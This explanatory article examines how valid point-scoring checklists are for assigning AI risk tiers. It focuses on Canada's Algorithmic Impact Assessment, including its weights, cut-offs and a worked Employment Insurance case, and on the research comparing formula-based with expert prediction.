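# How valid are point-scoring checklists for classifying AI system risk?

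## What are point-scoring checklists for AI risk, and what would make one valid?

A point-scoring checklist is a questionnaire whose answers carry points that add up to a total. Some governments and research bodies use such checklists for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A project team answers questions about what its system does, whom it affects and which data it uses, and the total places the system in a risk tier. The tier sets how much outside review, public notice and human oversight the system gets. The main working example is Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), which federal departments must complete for automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or supports official decisions.

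Point-scoring checklists appeal to officials who want a quick, uniform way to pick out the systems that need outside experts, since no department can send them every piece of software. When New South Wales, an Australian state, rewrote its AI assessment process, its Office for AI presented the change as a replacement for "lengthy, subjective self-assessments". iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reported an estimate that evaluations could shrink from days to under half an hour.

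A checklist can be fast and uniform and still assign the wrong tier. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, observed that governments and companies had released many of the best-known tools of this kind without any public evaluation of their usability or effectiveness.

### Items, weights, total and cut-offs

A point-scoring checklist has four parts. An item is one scored question, and its weight is the number of points an answer can add. The total is the sum of the points, and a cut-off is the total at which a system moves from one risk tier to the next.

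A hypothetical checklist gives a system 4 points if it uses personal data, 3 if its decisions are hard to reverse, and 2 if nobody can explain its outputs. Systems that score 5 or more go in the upper tier. A chatbot that meets only the personal data criterion scores 4 and stays in the lower tier. Raising the weight on personal data to 5 would move it to the upper tier, although the chatbot itself hasn't changed. The people who design a checklist therefore need reasons for the weights and cut-offs they choose.

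The World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group, reports that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the federal body in charge of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), sets the points for each question by judging how significant it is compared with the others. The weights therefore reflect what officials consider important, rather than estimates from past failures, which medical risk scores often use. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk items worth up to 169 points, and the percentage a system reaches puts it in one of four impact levels, from Level I (little to no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). Another 41 questions about safeguards can reduce the total.

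Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must meet the requirements that match its system's AIA level. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* makes peer review compulsory at Levels II, III and IV, so a Level I system can go live without it. Higher levels also require stricter review and more human involvement in decisions. At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test and monitor outcomes, and give people a way to challenge a decision. A system scored too low therefore keeps these safeguards but loses the extra ones, and if it is placed at Level I, it can skip the peer review that might have caught the error. A score that is too high wastes reviewers' time.

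### Which tools add up points

Point-scoring tools are less common than the number of AI questionnaires suggests. The US federal Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council's Algorithmic Impact Assessment shares its name with Canada's AIA, has a similar web form and covers similar subjects. But when Johnson and Heidari compared the two, they found only a handful of shared questions, and only the Canadian form calculated a score. At that time, in March 2023, the American form was an alpha version that no agency had to use. Whether any agency still relies on it in late 2026 is unclear.

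The *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool* from Smart Dubai, the government office now called Digital Dubai, uses points to score how well a team follows ethics guidelines rather than to classify risk. The team first uses a table, without points, to classify its system's decisions as non-significant, significant or critical. It then grades itself on each guideline that applies to decisions of that type, with 1 point for full performance, 0.7 for partial and 0 for none. Guidelines phrased as "should" weigh more than those phrased as "should consider". Smart Dubai calls a total score above 70% decent and one below 50% a sign that the project needs more safeguards before it goes ahead.

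A team that rates itself "partial" on every guideline scores exactly 70%. Changing one of those ratings to "full" moves it into the top band.

The office offered the tool as voluntary and unaudited. According to a case study from U4SSC, a United Nations initiative on smart cities, Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority made the toolkit compulsory for all its AI-driven systems and ran the self-assessment on 15 projects. The United Arab Emirates' national AI site carries a version with the same two strengths of recommendation. In April 2026, Digital Dubai launched an AI Integration Matrix, which sorts government AI into four types, based on whether a system is an agent or a document-retrieval system and whether it is internal or public-facing. The matrix is for planning investments and does not produce a score.

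The fourth case is a research paper from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) collects 245 questions from seven frameworks, including Canada's AIA. To show how a company might check itself against the European Union's AI Act, the paper matches 21 questions to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and gives one point for each "yes". A total of 21 means full compliance. Below that, the user picks the threshold that separates partial compliance from non-compliance. Here too, the scoring has a flaw. Questions that don't apply are exempt from scoring, but full compliance still takes 21 points, so a system with one inapplicable question can reach only 20.

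| Tool | What a high total means | Points | Cut-offs | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AIA | More risk | 65 weighted items, up to 169 points | Just above 25%, 50% and 75% | Mandatory for federal departments, 2026 | Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat |
| US CIO Council assessment | No total | None | None | Voluntary alpha version, March 2023 | Johnson and Heidari |
| Dubai self-assessment | Better ethics performance | 1, 0.7 or 0 per guideline, weighted by wording | 50% and 70% | Voluntary, though the roads authority made it compulsory for its own systems | Smart Dubai |
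| 21-question score | Fuller compliance with the EU AI Act | 1 per "yes" | 21, plus a threshold the user picks | Worked example in a research paper | Lee and colleagues |

Of the four, only the AIA adds up points for risk and attaches legal duties to the result. Higher Dubai and CSIRO scores are better, and they grade the conduct of the people running a system more than the danger of the system. A hospital triage tool could get a perfect score on either and still be the riskiest software the hospital uses.

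### Tiers without points

Legislators can also classify risk with a list instead of a point score, as the EU AI Act does. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains that the Act prohibits some uses outright. It treats a system as high-risk if the system belongs to a product that EU safety law already covers, or if its use, such as helping judges interpret the law, appears in an annex of critical areas. Most other systems face no mandatory requirements. An assessor has to decide whether a system fits a description, which is usually easier than deciding how many points it deserves.

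The list does leave room for judgment. A provider can take a system in a listed area out of the high-risk class by concluding that it poses no significant risk in actual use. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but Gasiola and colleagues point out that EU institutions have never published a method for calculating it. They warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever method puts their system in a lower class. A dangerous use that nobody foresaw also stays off the list until the European Commission shows that it is at least as risky as the uses already there.

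Most of this has yet to take effect. EU governments gave final approval to a set of amendments at the end of June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the duties for the listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and the deadline for high-risk AI inside regulated products moves to August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026.

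Australia's federal government uses a matrix. Its *Artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* is for teams in federal agencies, and the accompanying guidance, *Inherent risk assessment*, has them rate several kinds of risk, such as unfair discrimination or loss of access to services, by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A separate *Risk consequence guidance table* describes each level of harm, from "insignificant" to "severe". The team then looks up the cell where the two ratings meet. In the five-by-five grid from the government's earlier pilot, *Threshold assessment*, a major harm rates high if it is "possible" but medium if it is "unlikely". A system in the pilot could skip the full assessment only if every risk rated low.

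In the Australian assessment, the highest rating on any one risk becomes the rating for the whole system, whereas in a points total many reassuring answers can outweigh one alarming answer. Australian teams that are uncertain or disagree must also choose the higher rating, while Canadian teams that do not know the answer to an AIA question must select the option with the lowest score.

Assessors using a risk matrix have to estimate harm directly, which is hard. Points checklists are easier to fill in because they mostly cover facts about the system, but whoever sets the weights decides how those facts relate to harm, and somebody has to check that link.

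### What a valid tier would have to show

In the study of measurement, a score is valid when it supports the use people make of it. Officials use an AI risk tier to send more scrutiny where more harm is likely, so the evidence for its validity, which comes in several kinds, has to bear on that use.

The most basic requirement is inter-rater reliability, or how consistently different assessors give the same case the same score or tier. Suppose two officials separately complete the AIA for a system that sorts visa applications, and one scores it Level I and the other Level II. Whether the system gets a peer review then depends on which official's assessment is used.

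Counting how often assessors agree overstates their consistency, because two people who both put nearly everything in the low tier will agree often by luck. Kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Let two assessors sort the same 100 AI systems into a low and a high tier:

| | Assessor B: low | Assessor B: high |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor A: low | 70 | 10 |
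| Assessor A: high | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 systems out of 100, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each of them puts 80% of systems in the low tier and 20% in the high one. If they did so at random, they would both say "low" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both say "high" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, which gives a chance agreement of 0.68. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

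κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so the kappa here is fairly weak despite 80% agreement. The table shows why. At least one assessor put 30 systems in the high tier, the ones that matter to a regulator, but the assessors agreed on only 10 of them.

Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on how often assessors agree. If the two assessors had split the systems evenly between the tiers and still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60. With four ordered tiers, researchers often use weighted kappa, which penalises a three-level disagreement more than a one-level disagreement.

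Content validity is whether a checklist's items cover the harms that matter and fit the systems being assessed. Gaps can be found without statistics. Johnson and Heidari had 38 students each fill in one of three impact assessments for an imagined video chatbot. One student who used the Canadian form objected that it didn't ask about accessibility or about which groups the system might harm disproportionately. The Treasury Board has since added questions on accessibility. Several students whose chatbot was general-purpose found that the form did not suit it because it asks for a specific end use. This complaint is more relevant now that so much public-sector AI starts from a general-purpose model. But the students had 80 minutes and a one-paragraph description of the product, so some of their trouble came from the exercise and not the form.

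Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts the outcome it is meant to forecast. Testing it requires a criterion, which is an outcome observed independently of the score. For systems that screen benefit claims, the criterion might be the share of refusals that an appeal body overturns in the first year. If high-scoring systems do not have a larger share of refusals overturned than low-scoring ones, the score does not forecast that harm.

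A defender of the AIA could reply that an impact level describes the stakes of a decision and doesn't forecast anything. Software that helps decide asylum claims, for example, is high-stakes even if it never makes an error. That is a fair reading of the word "impact", but the levels would still have to be checked against a different criterion, an independent judgment of how much each decision matters to the people it affects. And because a higher level brings more review, the tiers still assume that review does more good at higher levels.

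Two numbers summarise different aspects of predictive validity. The first, the AUC ("area under the curve"), measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. If five AI systems score 20, 30, 45, 50 and 70 points, and the ones at 45 and 70 later cause serious harm, there are six ways to pair a harmful system with a harmless one. The harmful system scores higher in every pair except 45 against 50, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

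A checklist is well calibrated if outcomes occur about as often as its scores or tiers imply. If a government announced that one in ten systems in its third tier would have a serious incident within a year, then about four of 40 such systems should have one. A score can rank systems well and still be badly calibrated. Adding 20 points to every system in the example above leaves the AUC at 0.83, because the order has not changed, but it may put several systems on the wrong side of a cut-off. That is a serious fault in a tool that works entirely through cut-offs, and the AUC cannot reveal it. The AIA has a more basic problem. Its levels have labels such as "moderate impact" and "high impact" but no rates, so nobody can check their calibration until someone defines each label in numbers.

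### Agreement without accuracy, and accuracy without agreement

A checklist can be perfectly reliable and still be useless for classifying risk. If it gave each AI system one point for every letter in its name, all assessors would reach the same total, for a kappa of 1, but the total would have no bearing on harm.

Real checklists can slide in that direction because assessors agree most easily on items that ask whether something exists, such as a policy, a log or a complaints procedure. One student in the classroom study noticed that many of the Canadian questions about safeguards asked whether a procedure existed but set no requirements for its content. Two assessors would both tick "yes" whether the complaints process was excellent or just a mailbox nobody checks. Lee and colleagues say their own yes/no questions also risk a "checkbox mentality" unless the answers come with evidence. Questions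 about the quality of a safeguard get closer to what matters, but they are vaguer, so assessors disagree more. A student who used Microsoft's largely open-ended template complained that its answers "could vary a lot depending on who fills out" the form.

So designers cannot simply give up agreement in pursuit of better questions, because inconsistent scoring puts a ceiling on validity. If part of a system's total reflects who filled in the form, that part is noise, and noise does not predict harm. Charles Spearman, an early statistician of mental testing, worked out the size of the loss in 1904. The correlation a researcher observes equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the two reliabilities:

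observed r = true r × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the criterion)

Reliability here means the share of the variation in a measure that comes from real differences between the cases. It differs from kappa, though both fall as assessors become less consistent. Suppose the true correlation between what a checklist is meant to measure and later harm is 0.6, which would be impressive. If the scoring has a reliability of 0.5 and the record of harms has a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.38. Even if the record of harms were perfect and the true correlation were 1, a scoring reliability of 0.5 would limit the observed correlation to √0.5, or about 0.71.

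A study that found a weak link between tier and harm would therefore be hard to interpret by itself. The items might miss what makes a system dangerous, or assessors might be answering good items too inconsistently for the link to show. The first problem calls for new questions, and the second calls for clearer definitions and trained assessors. A government would need to measure agreement between assessors separately to know which remedy to fund.

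## How does Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment turn answers into a tier?

Canadian departments have had to complete an AIA for new automated decision systems since April 2020, the compliance date in the first Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The form has nearly doubled in length, from around 57 questions in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, a web version that predates the Directive, to 106 in the version that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described on 28 May 2026.

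### From answers to a percentage

The 65 risk questions add up to the raw impact score, and the 41 safeguard questions add up to a separate mitigation score. The risk questions fall into six areas:

| Risk area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups at a disadvantage, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who answers for it | 9 | 17 |
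| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning, use of protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision, such as benefits or border control | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, finances and the environment, and how long they last | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, sources | 16 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | | 65 | 169 |

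Data is the largest area, slightly ahead of impact, so full marks for impact alone would leave a system at Level II.

The mitigation score has a maximum of 77 points, with 10 for consultations inside and outside government and 67 for measures on data quality, fair procedure and privacy. A team that reaches 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, gets 15% off its raw score, and a team with fewer points gets no reduction.

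The assessment then converts the remaining score to a percentage of 169 points. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%. Level II therefore starts at 44 points, Level III at 87 and Level IV at 129.

For example, a system with 48 raw points has 28% of the maximum, which puts it at Level II. If the team also has 62 mitigation points, the deduction leaves 40.8 points, or 24%, and the system drops to Level I. With 61 mitigation points, it would stay at Level II, so a team near a cut-off has a reason to look for one more safeguard to tick.

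The published bands also have small gaps between them. A total of 43 points is 25.4%, which is too high for Level I as written and too low for Level II. Totals of 85, 86, 127 and 128 fall into similar gaps between the higher levels. In those cases the tier depends on how the software rounds.

### What each level requires

The Directive lists duties for each level. The table follows the April 2023 text, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published after its third review of the policy.

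| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert | At least one qualified expert | At least two qualified experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice wherever clients use the service | The same, plus published documentation on the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | A general one, published | An individual one with every refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
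| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The three cut-offs trigger very different requirements. Moving from Level I to Level II adds an outside expert, a public notice, individual reasons for refusals, and a Gender-based Analysis Plus, which studies how the system affects people who differ in sex, age, disability and similar respects. The 50% cut-off determines whether software may decide a case with no official involved. Crossing 75% mostly adds a second reviewer, stricter training and higher-level approval, so an error at that cut-off would harm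 clients less than an error at a lower one.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would narrow the gap between the requirements for Levels I and II. Under that draft, clients of Level I systems would also get a notice, and the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme would have to approve Level I and II systems. Peer review requirements would not change, with none at Level I. The Secretariat's instructions of May 2026 already require departments to approve their AIAs, a requirement from the same set of changes.

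### Who fills in the form, and who checks it

The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, or another official whom the department names, must make sure the AIA is complete. In practice the project leads fill it in, first at the start of the design phase, to learn which safeguards to build, and again before launch, to confirm that the answers match the system they built. The department publishes the second version on the government's open data portal. After that it must review the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

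The Secretariat recommends a team with several kinds of expertise, but departments did not always use one. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials who oversee the form, told Kaye in an interview for *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that IT departments often ran the earlier assessments. He said technical staff without a background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped to do them. This matters for scoring because many impact questions require a judgment about rights, dignity or economic interests.

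The answers get less checking than the legal weight of the result might suggest. The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer maintains the tool, oversees compliance and helps departments that ask. But Deshaies told Kaye that agencies have no obligation to work with his team, though he thought the assessments were better when they did. The Government of Canada's online form, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, stores answers only on the user's computer, so the Secretariat cannot see draft scores in it. Departments must be ready to supply supporting documents on request.

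Project leads complete their own AIAs, and from Level II upwards peer reviewers provide an outside view. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, valued peer review partly because an outside expert can corroborate the project leads' claims. At Level I, the checking falls to the department's own officials and to any member of the public who reads the form. The review also found that some departments had published their AIAs only after the system was running. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) required publication before launch.

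### Where the weights came from

In 2018 Noel Corriveau, a government lawyer advising the Secretariat on AI, wrote *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a proposal for a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He called scoring "currently our greatest challenge". His team had built two scoring systems and thought neither was optimal. At that stage each answer counted towards five categories, such as socioeconomic impact and the complexity of the system, and could add or remove risk in each.

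Corriveau wanted to run as many real use cases as possible through the form to see whether the levels matched what people expected. That test would have been useful but limited, because it would have compared the form with its testers' opinions, which can be wrong about which systems go on to cause harm.

According to Kaye, the Secretariat later used the simpler method of weighing each question against the others, and adjusted the scoring as it added new ones. Neither Corriveau nor Kaye reports that the weights were based on data about past failures, complaints or overturned decisions. The Government of Canada released the tool's code so that other countries could reuse it, and the weights in it are easy to change. Each weight is a number at the end of an answer's label, so changing the label of a "Yes" answer from "item1-3" to "item1-4" makes it add 4 points instead of 3.

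The Secretariat has since reviewed the Directive four times, and it could have used the later reviews to test the scoring. The third, which led to the 2023 amendments, covered the policy's scope, model bias, explanations and peer review, among other matters. Bitar and colleagues recommended new AIA questions on the reasons for automating. Their annex lists the wording and possible answers but no points, and the report describes no test of existing weights or cut-offs. According to a summary of the consultations by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, stakeholders asked it to examine in future reviews whether the existing requirements were effective.

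The fourth review, in 2024 and 2025, took up the AIA in more detail. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed questions on matters such as people a system wrongly includes or overlooks. The Secretariat's *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions* invited comments on each section of the new wording and on anything missing, but had no question about weights or cut-offs. Neither document reports a comparison of levels with outcomes.

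The officials had too little data to estimate the weights statistically. Bitar and colleagues counted only five published AIAs at the time of the third review, and Kaye counted 22 in 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. Nobody can estimate dozens of weights from 22 systems, especially when serious failures are rare. The Secretariat could still have run smaller tests, such as asking a few panels to rank those 22 systems by how much was at stake, without seeing the scores, and comparing the rankings with the levels the AIA assigned.

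The fourth-review draft would have departments record client complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where officials overrule the system. These records may provide the kind of criterion that has been missing for checking the weights.

### A worked case: Employment Insurance recalculations

One published assessment shows how the points add up. Officers who handle Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, may have to recalculate a claimant's payments when new information arrives. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* reports about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, with a surge to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme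 could then close the "no change" cases and assign officers to the rest.

The assessment used version 0.10.0 of the form, when the raw score had a maximum of 126. The model scored 30.

| Risk area | The model's points | Maximum in version 0.10.0 | Maximum in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | 27 | 22 |
| System | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Impact | 9 | 42 | 52 |
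| Data | 18 | 44 | 55 |
| Total | 30 | 126 | 169 |

Most of the points come from the data questions. The model uses personal information (4 points), draws on several data sources (4) and connects to other IT systems (4). It gets another 2 points because people's information is used in decisions about those same people. The last 4 points are 1 each for the data's security class, federal control of the data, the department's collection of the training data, and its collection of the input data.

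The 9 impact points indicate close to no impact, because the department picked the mildest option on every scored question in the area. It said that the system would only support officers, that the effects were reversible and brief, and that there would be "little to no impact" on rights, dignity, health, finances and the environment. Those answers still carry points, 2 for partial automation and 1 for each of the other seven, so 9 seems to be the lowest possible score for the impact area in that version.

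The project area's score is also odd. Its 2 points come from a question about what would happen if the department did *not* deploy the system. The department answered that it could not deliver the service in a timely or efficient way, and the form counted that as risk. There may be a reason for this, since a software failure does more harm to a service that depends heavily on software, but the same answer is also an argument for deploying the system.

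The most informative facts on the form earned no points because they appear in text boxes. There, the department reported that the model was 90% accurate at identifying "no change" claims, and described the worst case, in which the model marks a claim as unchanged although the person is owed more. The 90% could mean that the model catches 90% of the claims that need no change, or that 90% of the claims it marks as unchanged really are. If the second meaning is right, one in ten of the files it closes should have led to a different benefit, higher or lower. No scored question covers error rates or the number of people affected, so a model that handled 300 claims a year would have scored the same as one that handled 300,000.

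Some answers also seem inconsistent with each other. The department received 4 risk points for connecting to other IT systems, but also 1 mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connection to any other. It answered that the algorithm would not be difficult to interpret or explain, but later that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions when required. An outside reviewer would probably have questioned both pairs of answers.

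The mitigation score was 29 out of 46, short of the 37 needed for the deduction, so the score stayed at 30 points. As 30 is 24% of 126, the system was placed at Level I, which at the time did not require peer review, notice to claimants, Gender-based Analysis Plus or an official in the loop. The department did plan for agents to check a random sample of the "no change" claims by hand. It also planned for an officer to do the recalculation if a claimant enquired, though claimants who did not know about the model would have had little reason to do so.

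The system was also close to the cut-off. Another 3 points would have taken it to 33, or 26%, and Level II.

### A new version can move an unchanged system

Since that assessment, the maximum score has risen from 126 to 169, while the four percentage bands have stayed the same. The older form had 51 risk questions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, and the current one has 65. Because each cut-off is a percentage of the maximum, every added question raises the number of points a system needs to reach the next level. Level II now starts at 44 points instead of 33, and Level III at 87 instead of 65.

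If the Employment Insurance model kept its 30 points on the current form, it would score 18% instead of 24% and be 14 points short of Level II instead of 3. Its tier would stay the same, but some other systems would change tiers. A system with 70 points used to score 56%, which put it in Level III, where a human had to make the final decision. With 70 points on the current form, it would score 41% and fall in Level II, where the software may decide alone, even though neither the system nor its clients had changed.

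A real reassessment would also pick up points on the new questions, and the effect depends on how many. If a system has *s* points out of an old maximum *M*, and a revision adds *A* points to the maximum, of which the system collects *a*, its new percentage is

(s + a) / (M + A)

This is lower than the old percentage, s / M, whenever a / A is smaller than s / M, meaning that the system scores a smaller share of the available points on the new questions than it did on the old ones. The net addition here is 43 points, and the 70-point system would need to score 17 of them to stay at Level III.

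Only a fresh assessment could show which tier the Employment Insurance model would get today, because the questions have changed. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the revised wording but not the points. Many of the additions cover matters that the old form missed or scored only as safeguards, such as whether the algorithm keeps learning in use, whether it relies on stand-ins for protected characteristics, and whether the training data represent the clients. A question on controlling who has access to the system has moved from the mitigation part to the risk part. The Employment Insurance team had answered "no" to it, which at the time only failed to earn a safeguard point but may now add to the risk score.

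The Secretariat could defend the percentages by arguing that a score is a share of all the risks the form can detect. If the form now detects more kinds of risk, a system that shows none of the new ones is less risky relative to the rest. That argument works for ranking systems against one another. It is weaker for assigning levels, because each level has a fixed description and fixed duties. Level III means "high impact", and adding questions about machine learning to the form doesn't make a benefit decision less serious for the person who receives it.

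The Secretariat could avoid this problem when it revises the form by rescoring a set of past cases and adjusting the cut-offs so that unchanged systems keep their levels, unless there is a reason for a level to change. Test publishers do something similar, called equating, when they replace an exam with one of different difficulty. Without this step, a department that updates its AIA on schedule may end up with fewer duties. Anyone comparing the levels of published systems also has to check which version of the form each department used, because a Level II from 2024 and one from 2026 represent different totals.

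## Why do simple formulas often predict better than experts?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have repeatedly found that a formula predicts at least as well as an experienced professional who has the same facts, often even when the formula's weights are crude. The AIA is therefore not discredited merely because officials set its weights by judgment. This research is the strongest support for point-scoring checklists, but its findings depend on conditions that AI checklists only partly meet.

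Researchers call a prediction actuarial judgment when it comes from a fixed formula or table, and clinical judgment when a person makes it by weighing the case in their head. The word "clinical" comes from early studies of psychologists and psychiatrists, but the term also covers predictions by admissions committees, loan officers and parole boards.

### The comparisons since 1954

The debate grew after the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reports that Meehl found 16 to 20 studies comparing experts with formulas, and that the formula did about as well or better in all but one. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later put the number of these early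 studies at about 20, with no exceptions. One early study, on parole, used a simple tally much like a modern point-scoring checklist.

A later and much larger review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and about as accurate as experts in most of the others.

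A 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 67 studies from 56 years of research comparing formulas with mental health practitioners' predictions. In its strictest set of comparisons, formulas were 13% more accurate. Their advantage varied with the kind of prediction, the type of formula and the amount of information available. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) cites this review as evidence that formulas were "clearly superior" at predicting violence and other crime.

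In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. They measured how strongly predictions from formulas and from expert judgment correlated with later outcomes.

| What the predictions were about | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
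| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success, such as finishing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formula's 0.44 is more than 50% higher than the experts' 0.28, even though the experts knew the jobs and the organisations, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula used. The gap in the last row is tiny, and the expert figure there is based on only 161 students. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their most cautious correction for how well a formula would do on new applicants, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not do better on any of them.

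### Why experts lose to formulas that use the same facts

Predicting an outcome from several facts takes two steps. Someone decides which facts matter and records them, and then a person or a formula combines them. People are good at the first step but poor at the second. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) illustrates this with a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Expert doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' codings did predict survival.

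Researchers can also build a formula that imitates a particular expert. They estimate from the expert's past judgments how much weight the expert gave each fact on average, then apply those same weights to every case. Dawes reports that such a formula predicted better than the expert it imitated for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists distinguishing neurosis from psychosis, and for every student judge predicting grades in an Illinois study.

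The formula that imitates the expert uses no information the expert lacks, so its advantage must come from consistency. An expert may give more weight to past achievements for one applicant and to the interview for the next. These shifts would help if they reflected real insight, but in the research that Kuncel and colleagues review, the expert's departures from a consistent policy add almost no predictive power.

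A 1976 study by Robert Libby appeared to be an exception. He asked 43 loan officers to judge from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, while models of the officers' judgments classified 72% correctly. When Lewis Goldberg rescaled some lopsided ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the models did better than the officers they were based on. Dawes adds that using the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

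In a checklist such as the AIA, staff describe the system item by item and software adds up the points, a division of work that this research supports. It gives no reason to let an official look over the finished form and choose an impact level by intuition.

### Why the exact weights matter so little

Dawes calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are chosen to fit the outcome as closely as possible, for example by regression, and "improper" if they come from somewhere else, such as intuition. Every point-scoring checklist with judgment-based weights is therefore an improper linear model.

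Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan wanted to know how bad the weights could be before a model stopped working. They took five data sets and fixed only the direction of each predictor, so that higher grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They then drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each data set, and averaged the results. They also tried giving every predictor the same weight. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes.

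| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tried on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not reported |

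Random weights matched or beat the average human judge in all five rows. Equal weights beat the judges in every row, and they beat the fitted weights in three of the four rows that allow a comparison.

Part of the explanation is that adding up several imperfect predictors cancels some of their errors. Suppose there are M predictors, all on the same scale (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and each has some positive correlation with the outcome. The correlation of their equally weighted sum with the outcome is

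r(sum) = (sum of the separate correlations) / √(M + M(M − 1) × r̄)

where r̄ is the average correlation among the predictors themselves. If the predictors were perfect copies of one another, r̄ would be 1 and the denominator would be M, so the sum would do only as well as the average predictor. When r̄ is below 1, the denominator is smaller and the sum does better. The same reasoning explains why equal weights beat random ones. Each random model is itself a predictor with a positive correlation to the outcome, and averaging thousands of them evens out their weights, which produces the equally weighted model.

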